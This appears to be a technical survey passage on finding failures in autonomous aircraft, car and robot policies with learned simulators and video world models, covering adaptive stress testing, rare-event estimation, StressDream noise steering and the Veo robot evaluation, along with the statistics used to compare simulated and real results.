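In the aircraft study, the only learned part of the simulator is the disturbance model. It is built from many radar recordings of US airspace, and it supplies the starting positions in two-aircraft encounters and the pilots' commands when no warning is active. The simulator computes the aircraft's motion with hand-written equations. It assumes that sensors have no noise and that pilots always obey, five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after a later one.

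Lee and colleagues counted a near collision whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near collision in 18. Ordinary random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. They also searched 100 three-aircraft encounters, which started from a hand-made arrangement with all aircraft converging on one point, and found 25 near collisions.

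In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded. ACAS X had correctly told the higher aircraft to climb, but by the time its pilot responded, it was the lower one and climbed towards the other. With three aircraft, the search found cases where every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three followed the same climb rate. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search finds real problems.

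Some other failures show that a learned disturbance model can overestimate the probability of an event. In one group, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated vertically towards another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues say that real pilots would do this even less often than the model predicts, because ACAS X alerts them to nearby traffic well before it gives an instruction, and the simulator left out the effect of these alerts.

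The reported likelihoods are probability densities, not probabilities. One altitude-crossing failure, for example, has a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Because a density depends on the units of the disturbances, it can be used to rank failures within one model but not to estimate how often an airline should expect them.

Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side with the same random seeds, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS, the system it was meant to replace. They rewarded the search for a near collision with ACAS X and a safe outcome with TCAS. This applies the idea of searching for a large gap between an agent and a reference agent. From 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and, with the roles reversed, 39 on which only TCAS failed. In one ACAS X failure, TCAS had warned the pilots earlier. ACAS X warns later to avoid unnecessary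 alerts, and the designers have to decide whether fewer unnecessary alerts are worth an occasional failure of this kind.

### Pedestrians who run into stopped cars

Searching for the most probable failure doesn't guarantee a useful one. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the method tends to produce failures that the car could not have avoided, and to repeat the same kind. They tested a simple driving program at a pedestrian crossing, while the search controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. In a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, a pedestrian caused all 25 of the failures they requested, typically by moving too close to a car that had already stopped.

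One remedy is to count a collision only if the car drove badly beforehand. Corso and colleagues judged this with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of traffic rules written as formulas. If everybody followed the rules, there would be no collisions. For a car at speed v₁ behind a slower one at speed v₂, with no reaction time and equal braking b, the safe distance is

$$d = \max\left(0,\ \frac{v_1^2 - v_2^2}{2b}\right).$$

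With the study's braking value of 0.7 times gravity, a car travelling at 11.1 metres per second (40 km/h) needs about 9 metres to stop behind a stationary obstacle. Once the distance becomes unsafe, the rules require a certain response, and the program records the fraction of time steps in which the car responds improperly. A collision counts as a failure only if this fraction exceeds a chosen threshold.

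With the original reward, the car had done nothing wrong in the most common type of collision. With the new reward, it had behaved improperly at some point before every collision, and in most cases for more than a quarter of the episode. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from braking at all when a pedestrian walked out in front of it.

The other remedy is to pay the search for variety. The program cuts each path into the same number of segments and measures the average distance between corresponding segments of two paths. A new failure earns more reward the further it lies from those already found. This changed the mix considerably:

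| Cause of the failure | Original reward | Reward for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian gets too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

Even so, pedestrians caused 15 of the 25 failures. Corso and colleagues left combining the two remedies for later work.

A failure can be avoidable even when the agent isn't responsible for it. A careful driver often prevents a collision that would have been somebody else's fault, but an agent that never does so would go unpenalized under a rule based on blame. Most robot tasks also have no equivalent of a traffic code for assigning blame. The side-by-side search doesn't need such rules, but it does need a second system good enough to avoid the failure.

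### From a failure to a failure rate

Adaptive stress testing looks for the single most probable failure path, which may not belong to the most common kind of failure. Suppose an agent can fail in one way along a single path with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and in another way along any of 1,000 paths, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000. The search would report the first kind of failure, although the second is 100 times as common.

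Rare-event simulation estimates the total rate. The tester draws disturbances from a distribution q that makes trouble more common than it is under the model's distribution p, and then corrects for having done so:

$$\hat p_{fail} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{rollout } i \text{ fails}]\; \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in one rollout in 1,000 under the traffic model, and the agent crashes only in such rollouts. The tester makes the pedestrian step out in half of all rollouts, so each crash gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. If 400 of 1,000 rollouts end in a crash, the estimated crash rate is 0.4 × 0.002, or 8 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 4% of that figure. Ordinary simulation would need more than 800,000 rollouts for the same accuracy.

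In real cases, nobody knows beforehand which disturbances lead to crashes. In 2018, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used an algorithm that adjusted q step by step towards the crashes it found. They learned their traffic model from recordings of human drivers on US highways, and reported that their method needed 2 to 20 times fewer simulations than plain sampling.

The learned model now determines both how the other cars behave and, through its probabilities, the weights. If pedestrians step out once in 1,000 cases in the model but once in 10,000 in reality, the estimate in the example is ten times too high, however small its standard error. A path to a failure is less sensitive to such mistakes because an engineer can judge whether it could happen.

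### Models small enough to search completely

If the learned model is small, the tester doesn't need to search by trial and error. In 2023, Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues learned small environment models for standard control tasks such as landing a simulated spacecraft. Their method groups similar states into clusters and learns from recorded episodes how likely each action is to lead from one cluster to another. This produces a Markov decision process with a limited number of states.

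For a model of this kind, a program can compute the greatest chance of reaching a failure within n steps from every state:

$$q_n(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, q_{n-1}(s'),$$

where q is 1 in failure states. The calculation also yields the actions that lead there. In related work on testing reinforcement learning agents, Tappler and Aichernig used learned models to bring agents into dangerous situations and compare how safely they behaved from then on.

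This arrangement is appealing because the learned model only proposes the test, and the agent is then tested in the ordinary simulator. A mistake in the model therefore wastes a test but doesn't produce a false result. However, the method requires a reference environment in which failures have no serious consequences, and clustering is much harder when the state is a video, such as one of a kitchen.

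### Steering a video model through its starting noise

If a diffusion sampler adds no noise between steps, the earlier frames, the actions and the starting noise ε together determine the whole video. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for starting noise that produces a bad outcome, such as coffee beans spilling from a bag, without changing the model's weights.

They write the overall aim as a contest between the robot's actions a and the noise:

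$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \max_{\epsilon}\; C\big(f(\epsilon, o_{hist}, a)\big).$$

Here f is the video model, o_hist is the recent camera history, and C measures how clearly the unwanted event happens. The inner maximisation is the stress test, which looks for the worst video these actions could plausibly lead to. The outer minimisation picks the actions whose worst video is least bad.

The inner search goes like this:

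1. Draw the noise at random and generate a video.
2. Score how well the video matches a written description of the failure.
3. Work out a small change to the noise that should raise the score, and correct it so that the result still looks like random noise.
4. Generate a new video from the changed noise and repeat, 10 times for the robot model or 20 times for the driving model.
5. Keep the video with the highest score.

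The score comes from a vision-language model, a network that answers written questions about images. The program asks, for example, "Is the coffee bean spilled on the table?" and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$C_{sem} = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no}).$$

When yes has a probability of 0.2 and no has 0.8, the score is −1.4. With the probabilities reversed, it is +1.4. Unlike a plain yes or no, the score changes smoothly with the pixels, so the program can calculate which changes to the video would raise it. The tester can search for a different failure by writing a new question.

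The exact effect of the noise on the score is hard to calculate, because it passes through 50 denoising steps. For the driving model, this calculation didn't fit on a graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. Seo and colleagues use a shortcut and apply the direction that improves the video directly to the noise:

$$\nabla_\epsilon C \approx \beta\, \nabla_o C,$$

where o is the generated video and β is a constant. This assumes that each value in the video depends mainly on the noise value in the same position, and by about the same amount everywhere. On the robot model, where they could also calculate the exact gradient, the shortcut raised the score and the exact gradient didn't. They suspect rounding errors over the 50 steps. So the shortcut works in practice, but it isn't entirely clear why it beats the calculation it is meant to approximate.

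### Why the noise can't simply be turned up

Raising the temperature of a mixture-density model stretches its random draws. Making the starting noise 10% larger does not work the same way here, because of how random vectors behave in many dimensions.

The noise consists of D independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The square of each draw has mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared length of the whole vector has mean D and variance 2D. The length itself is therefore close to √D. A small change in the length R changes R² by 2R times as much, so the spread of the length is about

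$$\frac{\sqrt{2D}}{2\sqrt{D}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \approx 0.71,$$

whatever D is. Ctrl-World, the robot model in the study, has D = 57,600. Its noise has a length of about 240, give or take 0.7, and a vector 10% longer lies some 34 spreads away. The model practically never met such a vector in training.

| Model | Noise values | Typical length | 10% longer, in spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom model of 2018, one step | 64 | 8 | 1.1 |
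| Toy car in the StressDream study, one step | 1,024 | 32 | 4.5 |
| Ctrl-World, robot video | 57,600 | 240 | 34 |
| Vista, driving video | 921,600 | 960 | 136 |

This may help explain why Ha and Schmidhuber could raise the temperature of their Doom model without making it unusable. Their highest setting made each draw about 14% longer, and in 64 dimensions a draw at the normal temperature can easily be that long by chance.

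Nearly all random vectors lie in a region called the *typical set*. The density is highest at the zero vector, but in Ctrl-World that vector lies about 340 spreads from the typical length, so random draws almost never come near it. Applying the likelihood reward of adaptive stress testing to this noise would therefore pull the noise towards zero, away from the typical set.

StressDream uses three penalties to keep the noise in the typical set. The first compares the length with √D:

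$$C_{norm} = -\big(\lVert \epsilon \rVert - \sqrt{D}\big)^2.$$

Length alone isn't enough, since noise can have the right length and still contain a pattern. The second penalty shuffles the values, cuts them into m blocks of k values, and checks that the positions within a block have variance 1 and no correlation with each other:

$$C_{iso} = -\frac{1}{k}\,\big\lVert \hat\Sigma - I \big\rVert_F^2, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \epsilon_i \epsilon_i^{\top}.$$

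The third guards against patterns across the image, such as smooth blotches or fine ripples. It splits the noise into spatial frequencies, sorts them into B bins, and penalises differences in average power p̂ between the bins:

$$C_{spec} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} (\hat p_b - \bar p)^2.$$

As a further safeguard, the program rescales the noise whenever its length strays more than 3 from √D.

These penalties exclude strange noise but not improbable outcomes, because noise vectors that look ordinary can still produce an event that the model generates only once in a million draws. StressDream therefore shows that the model can generate a failure, but it doesn't estimate how likely that failure is. The tester also can't correct for the search afterwards, as one would in rare-event simulation, because the optimised noise doesn't come from a known distribution q.

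### A car whose steering sometimes reverses

Seo and colleagues first tested the method on a problem where they knew the right answer. They simulated a small car that drives at a constant 1 metre per second. Every 0.05 seconds, its steering command has a 20% chance of being reversed. The car fails if it enters a circle of radius 25 centimetres. They trained an image-based world model on 4,000 random drives and then gave it 5,000 new combinations of a starting image and a list of steering commands. To find out which combinations could end in the circle, they simulated each 10,000 times with the true rules.

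StressDream detected most of the dangerous drives and rarely flagged a safe one. Ordinary rollouts missed many dangerous drives, even when the researchers judged each drive by the worst of ten rollouts. Steering without the three penalties produced many false alarms, and so did classifier guidance, a common technique that pushes the image towards a goal during denoising.

The penalties also kept the generated images close to the training data. On a measure where higher means further away, ordinary rollouts scored 167, StressDream 172, classifier guidance 195, and steering without any penalty 697. Dropping only the length penalty raised StressDream's score to 206. Dropping only the frequency penalty left it at 172, so the frequency penalty contributed almost nothing in this small model.

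This experiment supports the central idea, but it measured the distance to the circle directly and used exact gradients, whereas the full method uses a vision-language model and the shortcut. The labels can also be wrong. A drive with a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering the circle has a 37% chance of never entering it in 10,000 simulations, and the study then counts it as safe. Some of the few false alarms may therefore have been correct warnings.

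### Collisions and spilled coffee

For driving, Seo and colleagues used Vista, a video model that predicts 2.5 seconds of front-camera footage from the car's planned path. They trained it further on driving recordings that included collisions. The test set contained 100 scenes in which something relevant was about to happen, such as a pedestrian crossing or a car merging, and 200 scenes just before a collision. According to evaluators not used in the steering, StressDream produced the described event more clearly than the best of an equal number of random videos. On five rare events, 20 steps of StressDream still did better than a random search of 40 videos. Picture quality fell somewhat in the later steps, though less than without the penalties.

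Seo and colleagues then tried to steer the original Vista, which had not trained on collisions, into a crash, but it couldn't produce one. In one scene, the other vehicle disappeared instead. The original model's videos matched the description of a collision less well than random videos from the retrained model. They take this as evidence that steering doesn't invent events the model hasn't learned. But a tester who ran the same search in the original model would have found no collisions and might have concluded that the driving was safe.

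The robot experiments used Ctrl-World, which predicts one second of video at a time from three cameras. The six tasks included stacking wooden blocks, pouring coffee beans into a bowl and putting an open bag of beans into a container. For each task, the researchers retrained the model on 100 to 250 recordings of a person operating the robot, including both successes and failures. They then took 100 other recordings that ended in failure, gave the model the starting images and the robot's movements, and had people judge whether the generated videos showed a failure. Steering raised the share of failures detected from 54% to 94%.

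That detection rate has to be read alongside the false alarm rate, since a method that predicted failure every time would detect 100% of failures. When the researchers steered recordings that had ended in success, the model generated failures for some of them too. They argue that these aren't necessarily false alarms, because a risky movement can succeed by luck, and many of the movements did look risky. This is reasonable, but one recording per movement isn't enough to confirm it. Repeating each suspicious movement 20 times on the real robot would show whether it sometimes fails.

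A training experiment provides indirect evidence that failures found by steering are realistic. Seo and colleagues took 40 successful demonstrations per task and steered each one towards failure. They then trained π0.5, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, giving a weight of 1 to demonstrations that still succeeded under steering and 0.1 to those that didn't. On the real robot, this policy succeeded more often on every task than one trained on the same demonstrations with equal weights. The reported overall success rate rose from 39% to 71%. With 20 attempts at each of six tasks, random variation between attempts is unlikely to explain a difference that large. If the steered failures had been unrealistic, giving those demonstrations less weight probably wouldn't have helped.

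### Plausible in the model, plausible in the world

Seo and colleagues define a plausible outcome as one that the learned model supports, and they say plainly that this doesn't make it physically possible. A tester has to keep four cases apart:

| | Possible in the world | Impossible in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Within the model's range** | Beans spill from an open bag | A player jumps again in mid-air |
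| **Outside the model's range** | A crash, for a model that never saw one | Beans spill through a closed bag |

Steering is useful in the top left cell. In the top right cell, which includes the false jump from the Counter-Strike model, it can turn an occasional flaw into a regular one, because a search for bad outcomes can find them whether they come from physics or from a mistake in the model. Exponentially distorting a model's probabilities has the same weakness. Penalties on the noise can't prevent this, because even typical noise may produce the flawed video.

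The case in the bottom left cell leads to false reassurance, and so does an incomplete search. Two independent noise vectors in Ctrl-World lie about 340 apart, but the optimised noise stays much closer to its starting point, so StressDream refines one random draw rather than exploring the whole range of futures. A tester who finds no failure should at least repeat the search from several other draws. This is slow, since 20 steps with the driving model take about half an hour.

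The vision-language model is another source of error. The search sometimes raises the score without visibly changing what happens in the video, so a person still has to watch the result. The outcome also depends on the question, so a tester who asks only about spilled beans won't learn that the robot knocks over the cup.

The biggest gap for testing agents is that these experiments use a fixed list of movements instead of a closed loop, so they can't show whether a policy would respond to the first beans falling by straightening the bag. Because Ctrl-World generates one second at a time, a tester could steer one second, give the policy the result, let it choose its next movements, and repeat. A ten-second task with ten steering steps per second of video would require generating 100 clips. StressDream currently optimises such segments one after another, so it could miss a failure that depends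 on a harmless-looking event early on.

### Reusing failures that have already happened

Steering depends on a model trained on failures, and recordings of failures are scarce. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) generates more of them from existing recordings. It keeps the starting scene of a successful recording, replaces the robot's movements with ones transferred from a recorded failure, and uses a video model to generate what follows. StressDream instead keeps the robot's movements and changes the outcome.

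In Santhosh and colleagues' main task, an industrial one, a two-armed robot picks up a reel of electronic parts, passes it from one arm to the other and places it on a stack. They selected 75 videos of failures from 108 attempts to transfer a movement. The transferred movement led to the intended failure in 69 of the videos. Something else went wrong in the other six, so they label each video by what it shows and not by the failure they intended.

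They used the videos to train a failure detector, not to test a policy. On a separate set of real recordings, the detector recognised 33 of 36 failures, compared with 28 for the best detector trained only on real recordings. It raised no false alarms in 41 successful episodes, while the other detector raised them in five. The sample is small and comes from a single recording session, so the result is encouraging but preliminary.

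A tester could instead run the transferred movement only until the reel begins to slip, then let the frozen policy take over and try to recover. The movement would be one that a real robot had made, but the slip would still be the video model's prediction.

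## Changing the scene in which a video world model starts

StressDream keeps the recorded starting scene and searches for a bad continuation. A tester can also change the starting scene and let the video world model continue it as usual. The tester describes the change in words, such as "add a large teddy bear to the table". An image generator adds the bear to a photograph of the real scene, and the world model predicts what happens when the robot acts there.

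As in explicit perturbation, the tester names the change and so knows what is supposed to be different, but nobody has to program the consequences, which is also true of learned sampling. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025), one of the most thorough checks of the method, compares simulated results for a two-armed robot with more than 1,600 trials on real hardware.

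### From a sentence to a simulated robot

Google DeepMind fine-tuned Veo 2, a diffusion model that turns text into video, on robot recordings. The resulting model takes a picture of the scene and a list of the robot's future poses, and generates the frames that should follow. The robot has an overhead camera, a side camera and one on each wrist. The model generates all four views as tiles of a single picture, which helps keep them consistent.

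A test in a changed scene goes like this:

1. The tester takes a real picture from the overhead camera and describes the change. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, an image editor also known as Nano Banana, draws it.
2. If the robot is supposed to handle a new object, the tester rewrites its instruction too. For example, "put banana in bowl with handover" becomes "put pink brush in bowl with handover".
3. Another version of Veo 2 fills in the three missing camera views from the edited overhead picture.
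4. The frozen policy receives the four views and the instruction, and chooses its movements for the next second.
5. The video model generates the result, the policy acts on the new frames, and the cycle repeats until eight seconds have passed.
6. A person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

The rollout is closed-loop, so a policy that misses an object can try again, though in eight seconds it doesn't get many chances.

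Because of step 3, rollouts in changed scenes start from one edited picture and three generated ones, whereas those in unchanged scenes start from four real pictures. If the success rate falls after an edit, some of the fall may come from flaws in the generated views. A tester could measure this effect by keeping the overhead picture as it is, generating the other three views anyway, and seeing whether the success rate drops. Comparing one edited scene with another is safer because both go through the same steps.

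*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) describes an earlier method, Roboart, which skips the rollout. Roboart also edits pictures of the scene and uses a vision-language model to critique the edits. It then measures how unusual the edited pictures are with anomaly detection, and uses that to estimate how much the policy's performance will fall. This takes far less computation than generating videos. However, an unusual picture isn't always a difficult one, and a score for a single picture can't show what the robot would do wrong.

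### Robots that learned from demonstrations

The policies in the Veo study are *vision-language-action models*, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. They learned by imitating demonstrations that people gave over 12 months by operating the robots remotely, so the study is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning agents.

The procedure works with any frozen policy that acts on camera images, but the measured accuracy applies less well to policies trained by reinforcement learning. A policy that imitates people mostly moves as they did, and the robot recordings used to train a video model probably include many similar movements. Reinforcement learning can produce movements that no human operator would make, and the model's predictions for those may be worse.

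The risk is greater if the agent was trained in the same world model. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains robot policies by reinforcement learning inside the world model WorldGym and can start training from new images. Such a policy may have learned to exploit the model's errors, as the Doom agent did, and editing the starting scene wouldn't remove those errors. A tester should use a different world model or the real robot.

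### Two measures of agreement

Studies of this kind usually run several policies both in the model and on the real robot, then compare the success rates. The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs of rates follow a straight line. If x is a policy's real success rate and y its predicted one, and a bar marks the average over policies, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}.$$

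It is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 for a perfect falling line.

*Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures whether the model puts the policies in the right order. Two policies form a violation if the model orders them differently from the real trials, and the size of the violation is the difference between their real success rates. The tester finds the largest violation that involves each policy and averages these over all n policies:

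$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\; |x_i - x_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[(y_i < y_j) \ne (x_i < x_j)\big].$$

Lower is better, and 0 means that the order is entirely right. Take three hypothetical policies and two world models that try to predict their success rates:

| | Real | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Policy B | 60% | 30% | 50% |
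| Policy C | 50% | 35% | 35% |
| **MMRV** | | **0.07** | **0.27** |
| **Pearson correlation** | | **0.84** | **−0.42** |

The first model reverses only the order of B and C. Their real rates differ by 0.10, so the largest violations are 0 for A and 0.10 for both B and C, and MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 3 ≈ 0.07. The second model ranks A below both B and C. A's real rate differs from B's by 0.20 and from C's by 0.30, so the largest violations are 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.30 for C, and MMRV is (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.30) / 3 ≈ 0.27.

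Neither measure depends on the overall level of the predictions. The first model's rates are 25 percentage points too low on average, and lowering them all by another ten points would leave both measures unchanged. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) acknowledges that predicted and real success rates don't always match, but describes the results as useful for ranking policies. A ranking is enough for choosing the better of two policies, but not for deciding whether a robot is safe to use.

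MMRV can also be misleadingly low when the policies have similar real success rates. If those rates all lie between 5% and 10%, MMRV can't exceed 0.05, even if the model ranks the policies in exactly the reverse order.

### How well the model predicted the real trials

Google DeepMind first tested eight versions of its policy in familiar conditions, with five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The instructions included typos, rewordings and Spanish translations. The world model ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones but were lower.

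Five of the policies then faced four kinds of change:

- a red, green or blue cloth as the background;
- a small soft toy, 3 to 4 inches in size, as a distraction;
- a large soft toy, 10 to 12 inches in size;
- a new object for the robot to handle, such as a teacup or a toy elephant.

None of the toys or new objects had appeared in the policies' training. To check the predictions, the researchers rebuilt the edited scenes on a real table as closely as they could.

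For Policy A, which did best in familiar conditions, the model predicted that soft toys of either size would reduce performance the least, a new background would reduce it more, and a new object would reduce it the most. Results from the real trials largely matched these predictions, with a correlation of 0.86 and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.06.

An MMRV above zero means the model put at least one pair of conditions in the wrong order. If it swapped only one pair among the four conditions, the real success rates of that pair differed by 12 percentage points. That isn't negligible, but it is small if the other differences were much larger.

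The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it is based on only four conditions. If the predicted and real rates were unrelated and normally distributed, four points would still show a correlation of 0.86 or more about 7% of the time. The real trials behind each point make the rates more precise, but they don't add conditions. Support for the method therefore also depends on the comparisons across policies, where the predictions again correlated strongly with the real results, especially for backgrounds and soft toys. All five policies did badly with new objects, which made them hard to tell apart.

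The model predicted less success than the robot achieved, as it did in familiar conditions. The study reports that the model simulates contact poorly, particularly when objects are small. In one video, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Such errors probably cause more simulated attempts to fail than to succeed, which would explain the low predictions. In a stress test, this bias produces more false alarms than missed failures.

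Other video models have the opposite bias. Ma and colleagues found that the models they compared with their own, GigaWorld-1, often overestimated success, while GigaWorld-1 stayed closer to the real success rates. They also checked that GigaWorld-1 could show a robot both spilling things and placing them correctly. Testers therefore have to measure the bias of the video model they use rather than assume it is pessimistic.

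### Reaching for the banana

The generated videos also showed that when the instruction named an unfamiliar object, Policy A often sent the robot towards a familiar one instead. For example, when told to put the pink brush in the bowl, the robot moved towards the banana. According to the study, this mistake caused a significant portion of the failures with new objects.

The mistake looks like brittleness, because the brush is an ordinary household object on the same table and a person operating the robot could presumably pick it up. Like the CoinRun agents, the agent did something that had worked throughout training instead of what it was supposed to do.

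The video model's errors are also less likely to distort this finding than the success rates, because the robot heads for the wrong object before it touches anything, and the model's predictions are weakest when the gripper makes contact. The model might cause a generated brush to slip out of the gripper, but it is less likely to be the reason the robot never approaches a brush that is clearly visible in all the camera views. However, the study does not report how often the real robot made the same mistake, which would be the most direct confirmation.

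The test doesn't show what caused the mistake, because the object and the instruction changed together. The policy may not have learned the word "brush", may not recognise this brush, or may tend to pick up bananas. A tester could separate these explanations by leaving both objects on the table and changing only the instruction. Tseng and colleagues did something similar in their reversed table-clearing task, where the objects and workspace stay the same, so a new appearance can't explain a failure.

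### Dangerous scenes without the danger

Some tests would be unsafe to run on a real robot. Google DeepMind generated scenes with hazards such as sharp knives, hot objects or a person's hand, each with a request from a user. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept only the scenes where understanding the danger required both the picture and the request, and where something was ambiguous. For example, the user might ask for "the bottle" when there are several and one is unsafe to handle.

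The researchers left out requests that are dangerous however the robot moves, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device. A separate safety filter can reject those without a rollout. The remaining scenes test whether the policy chooses a safe way to carry out a reasonable request.

In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The simulated robot reached for the block and touched the hand. In another scene, the robot had to close a laptop that had scissors lying on it. It closed the lid without moving the scissors, which could have broken the screen. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

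This is good evidence that the method can find real hazards, but it doesn't show how reliable the method is. The study doesn't report what share of the predicted hazards turned out to be real, or how many scenes that looked safe in the model would have led to an accident. An agent that touches a hand also may not be brittle in the strict sense. If nothing in its training taught it to avoid hands, it may be just as dangerous in familiar scenes.

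### What an edited picture leaves out

Editing the starting picture is best suited to changes that the robot can see. A picture shows what a cup looks like but not how heavy or slippery it is. If the tester asks the image editor for a metal cup, the video model predicts how the cup behaves based on the recordings it was trained on. In a hand-written simulator, the tester can double the cup's weight without changing anything else, but there is no reliable way to do this by editing a picture.

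The edit also changes only the starting scene. It can put a person next to the table, but it can't make that person reach across four seconds into the rollout. To make that happen, the tester would have to interrupt the rollout and edit a generated frame, or steer the video towards the event.

Eight-second videos are too short for many tasks. Tseng and colleagues, for example, allow up to 20 seconds for clearing a table. Google DeepMind's goals for later work include generating consistent videos of a minute or more. It also plans to replace the human scorers with a vision-language model.

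*Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) already automates more of the process. For ten tasks, ChatGPT Images 2.0 adds distracting objects to the starting picture, and a vision-language model judges whether the robot succeeds. The instructions to the image editor require the robot's arm to stay visible, the original objects to stay where they are, and the task to remain solvable. The editor can still make a task impossible, for instance by drawing a box that blocks the only route to the target, so a person should check the edited pictures.

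### Elephants and tornadoes on the road

Self-driving car companies have adopted the same idea on a larger scale. Waymo (2026) presented the Waymo World Model in February 2026, an adaptation of Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model for generating interactive environments. Waymo's cars also use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, so the company trained the model further to generate lidar data along with camera images.

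Engineers can control the simulation in three ways:

- *Driving actions*: the simulated car can take a different route from the recorded one. An engineer can then ask whether the car could safely have driven on in a situation where it gave way.
- *Scene layout*: engineers can change the road, the traffic lights, and the positions and behaviour of other road users.
- *Language*: a written prompt can change the weather or the time of day, or describe an entirely new scene.

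Waymo shows its world model simulating drives past an elephant, near a tornado and behind a vehicle with furniture balanced on top. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would record.

Waymo calls the results hyper-realistic and says that the model stays realistic on routes that differ a lot from the recorded drive. Its announcement gives no figures to support this, doesn't compare the car's behaviour in simulation with its behaviour in the same situation on a real road, and reports no failures that the model helped to find. Waymo may well have such results internally, since its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. The published examples show what the model can generate, but not whether a car that fails in simulation would also fail on the road. As Wu and colleagues emphasise, smooth and coherent footage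 can still misrepresent the world, for example if a car disappears behind a lorry and never comes out.

Waymo could check some of these simulations by starting the model from the first seconds of a drive it hadn't trained on, running the same driving software, and comparing the result with what really happened. Dashcam scenes allow a partial check, because there is real video to compare with the generated camera images but no lidar recording. Waymo says that Genie 3's broad training lets it explore situations its fleet has never observed. Those are the hardest to verify, because nobody can tell whether a generated lidar recording of a tornado, for example, is accurate without a real one.

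Wayve, a British company, has released a similar system, GAIA-3. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes its predecessor, which already let engineers shape a scene with structured settings and could generate both common and rare driving situations. According to James (2025), GAIA-3 is larger, with 15 billion parameters, and was designed specifically to evaluate driving systems. The company also claims a fivefold reduction in rejected tests. That would make testing more efficient, but a test that passes the company's own quality check may still lead to the wrong conclusion about the driving software.

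There is slightly more evidence of validation for Wayve's GAIA-3 than in Waymo's case. EVMagz reports that in early internal tests, simulated performance in GAIA-3 matched real driving results more closely. That is the right kind of comparison, but outsiders can't assess it without knowing the number of drives, the conditions and the size of the remaining errors. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a UK government-funded project that examines the open question of whether models like GAIA-3 can be used in formal safety evaluations.

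NVIDIA's comparable model, OmniDreams, runs in real time and lets the driving policy control the simulated car in a closed loop. NVIDIA has published the code and the trained model, so outside researchers can check it against their own recordings, which is hard to do with a private system.

Waabi, a developer of self-driving lorries, considers a simulator suitable only for basic software tests if a vehicle behaves differently in it than in the same situation on the road. Waabi has an interest in a strict standard because it sells its technology partly on the realism of its own simulator, but the argument is sound. The Veo study comes closer to meeting this standard than the public announcements from Waymo and Wayve do.

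### Building the same scene by hand

The traditional alternative is to build the changed scene physically, which takes a lot of work. The Veo study still needs physical scenes as the reference for judging the generated ones. If a real trial takes three minutes, including resetting the scene, 1,600 trials take 80 hours of robot time. The study also added only one kind of change at a time. Combining its five tasks with three cloths, ten toys and five new objects would give 750 scenes. One attempt by each of five policies in every scene would take another 188 hours, not counting the time to set up the scenes.

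Testers can save some of this work by reusing real trials that others have already run. *RoboWorld* (2026) takes its starting images from RoboArena, a collection of real robot evaluations, and runs eight publicly available policies from them in a video model. Testers can use the real results to check the video model on the original scenes, but not on edited ones, because nobody has run a robot in those.

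After the image editor has drawn a scene, every policy can start from exactly the same picture, whereas a real toy may end up a few centimetres away each time somebody puts it back. The problem is worse on a closed test track. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* points out that people have to coordinate the vehicles by hand, which makes a test hard to repeat precisely. However, a physical toy has a size and weight that anyone can measure, while an image editor may draw the toy too large or make unrequested changes to a shadow or another object.

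Generated scenes also cover far more situations than physical ones. Waabi notes that test tracks usually have few props compared with the variety of real traffic, and that some situations are too dangerous to test there. But a physical scene includes all the physics, even effects nobody thought about. A real teacup can slide or tip over in ways that a video model has never learned.

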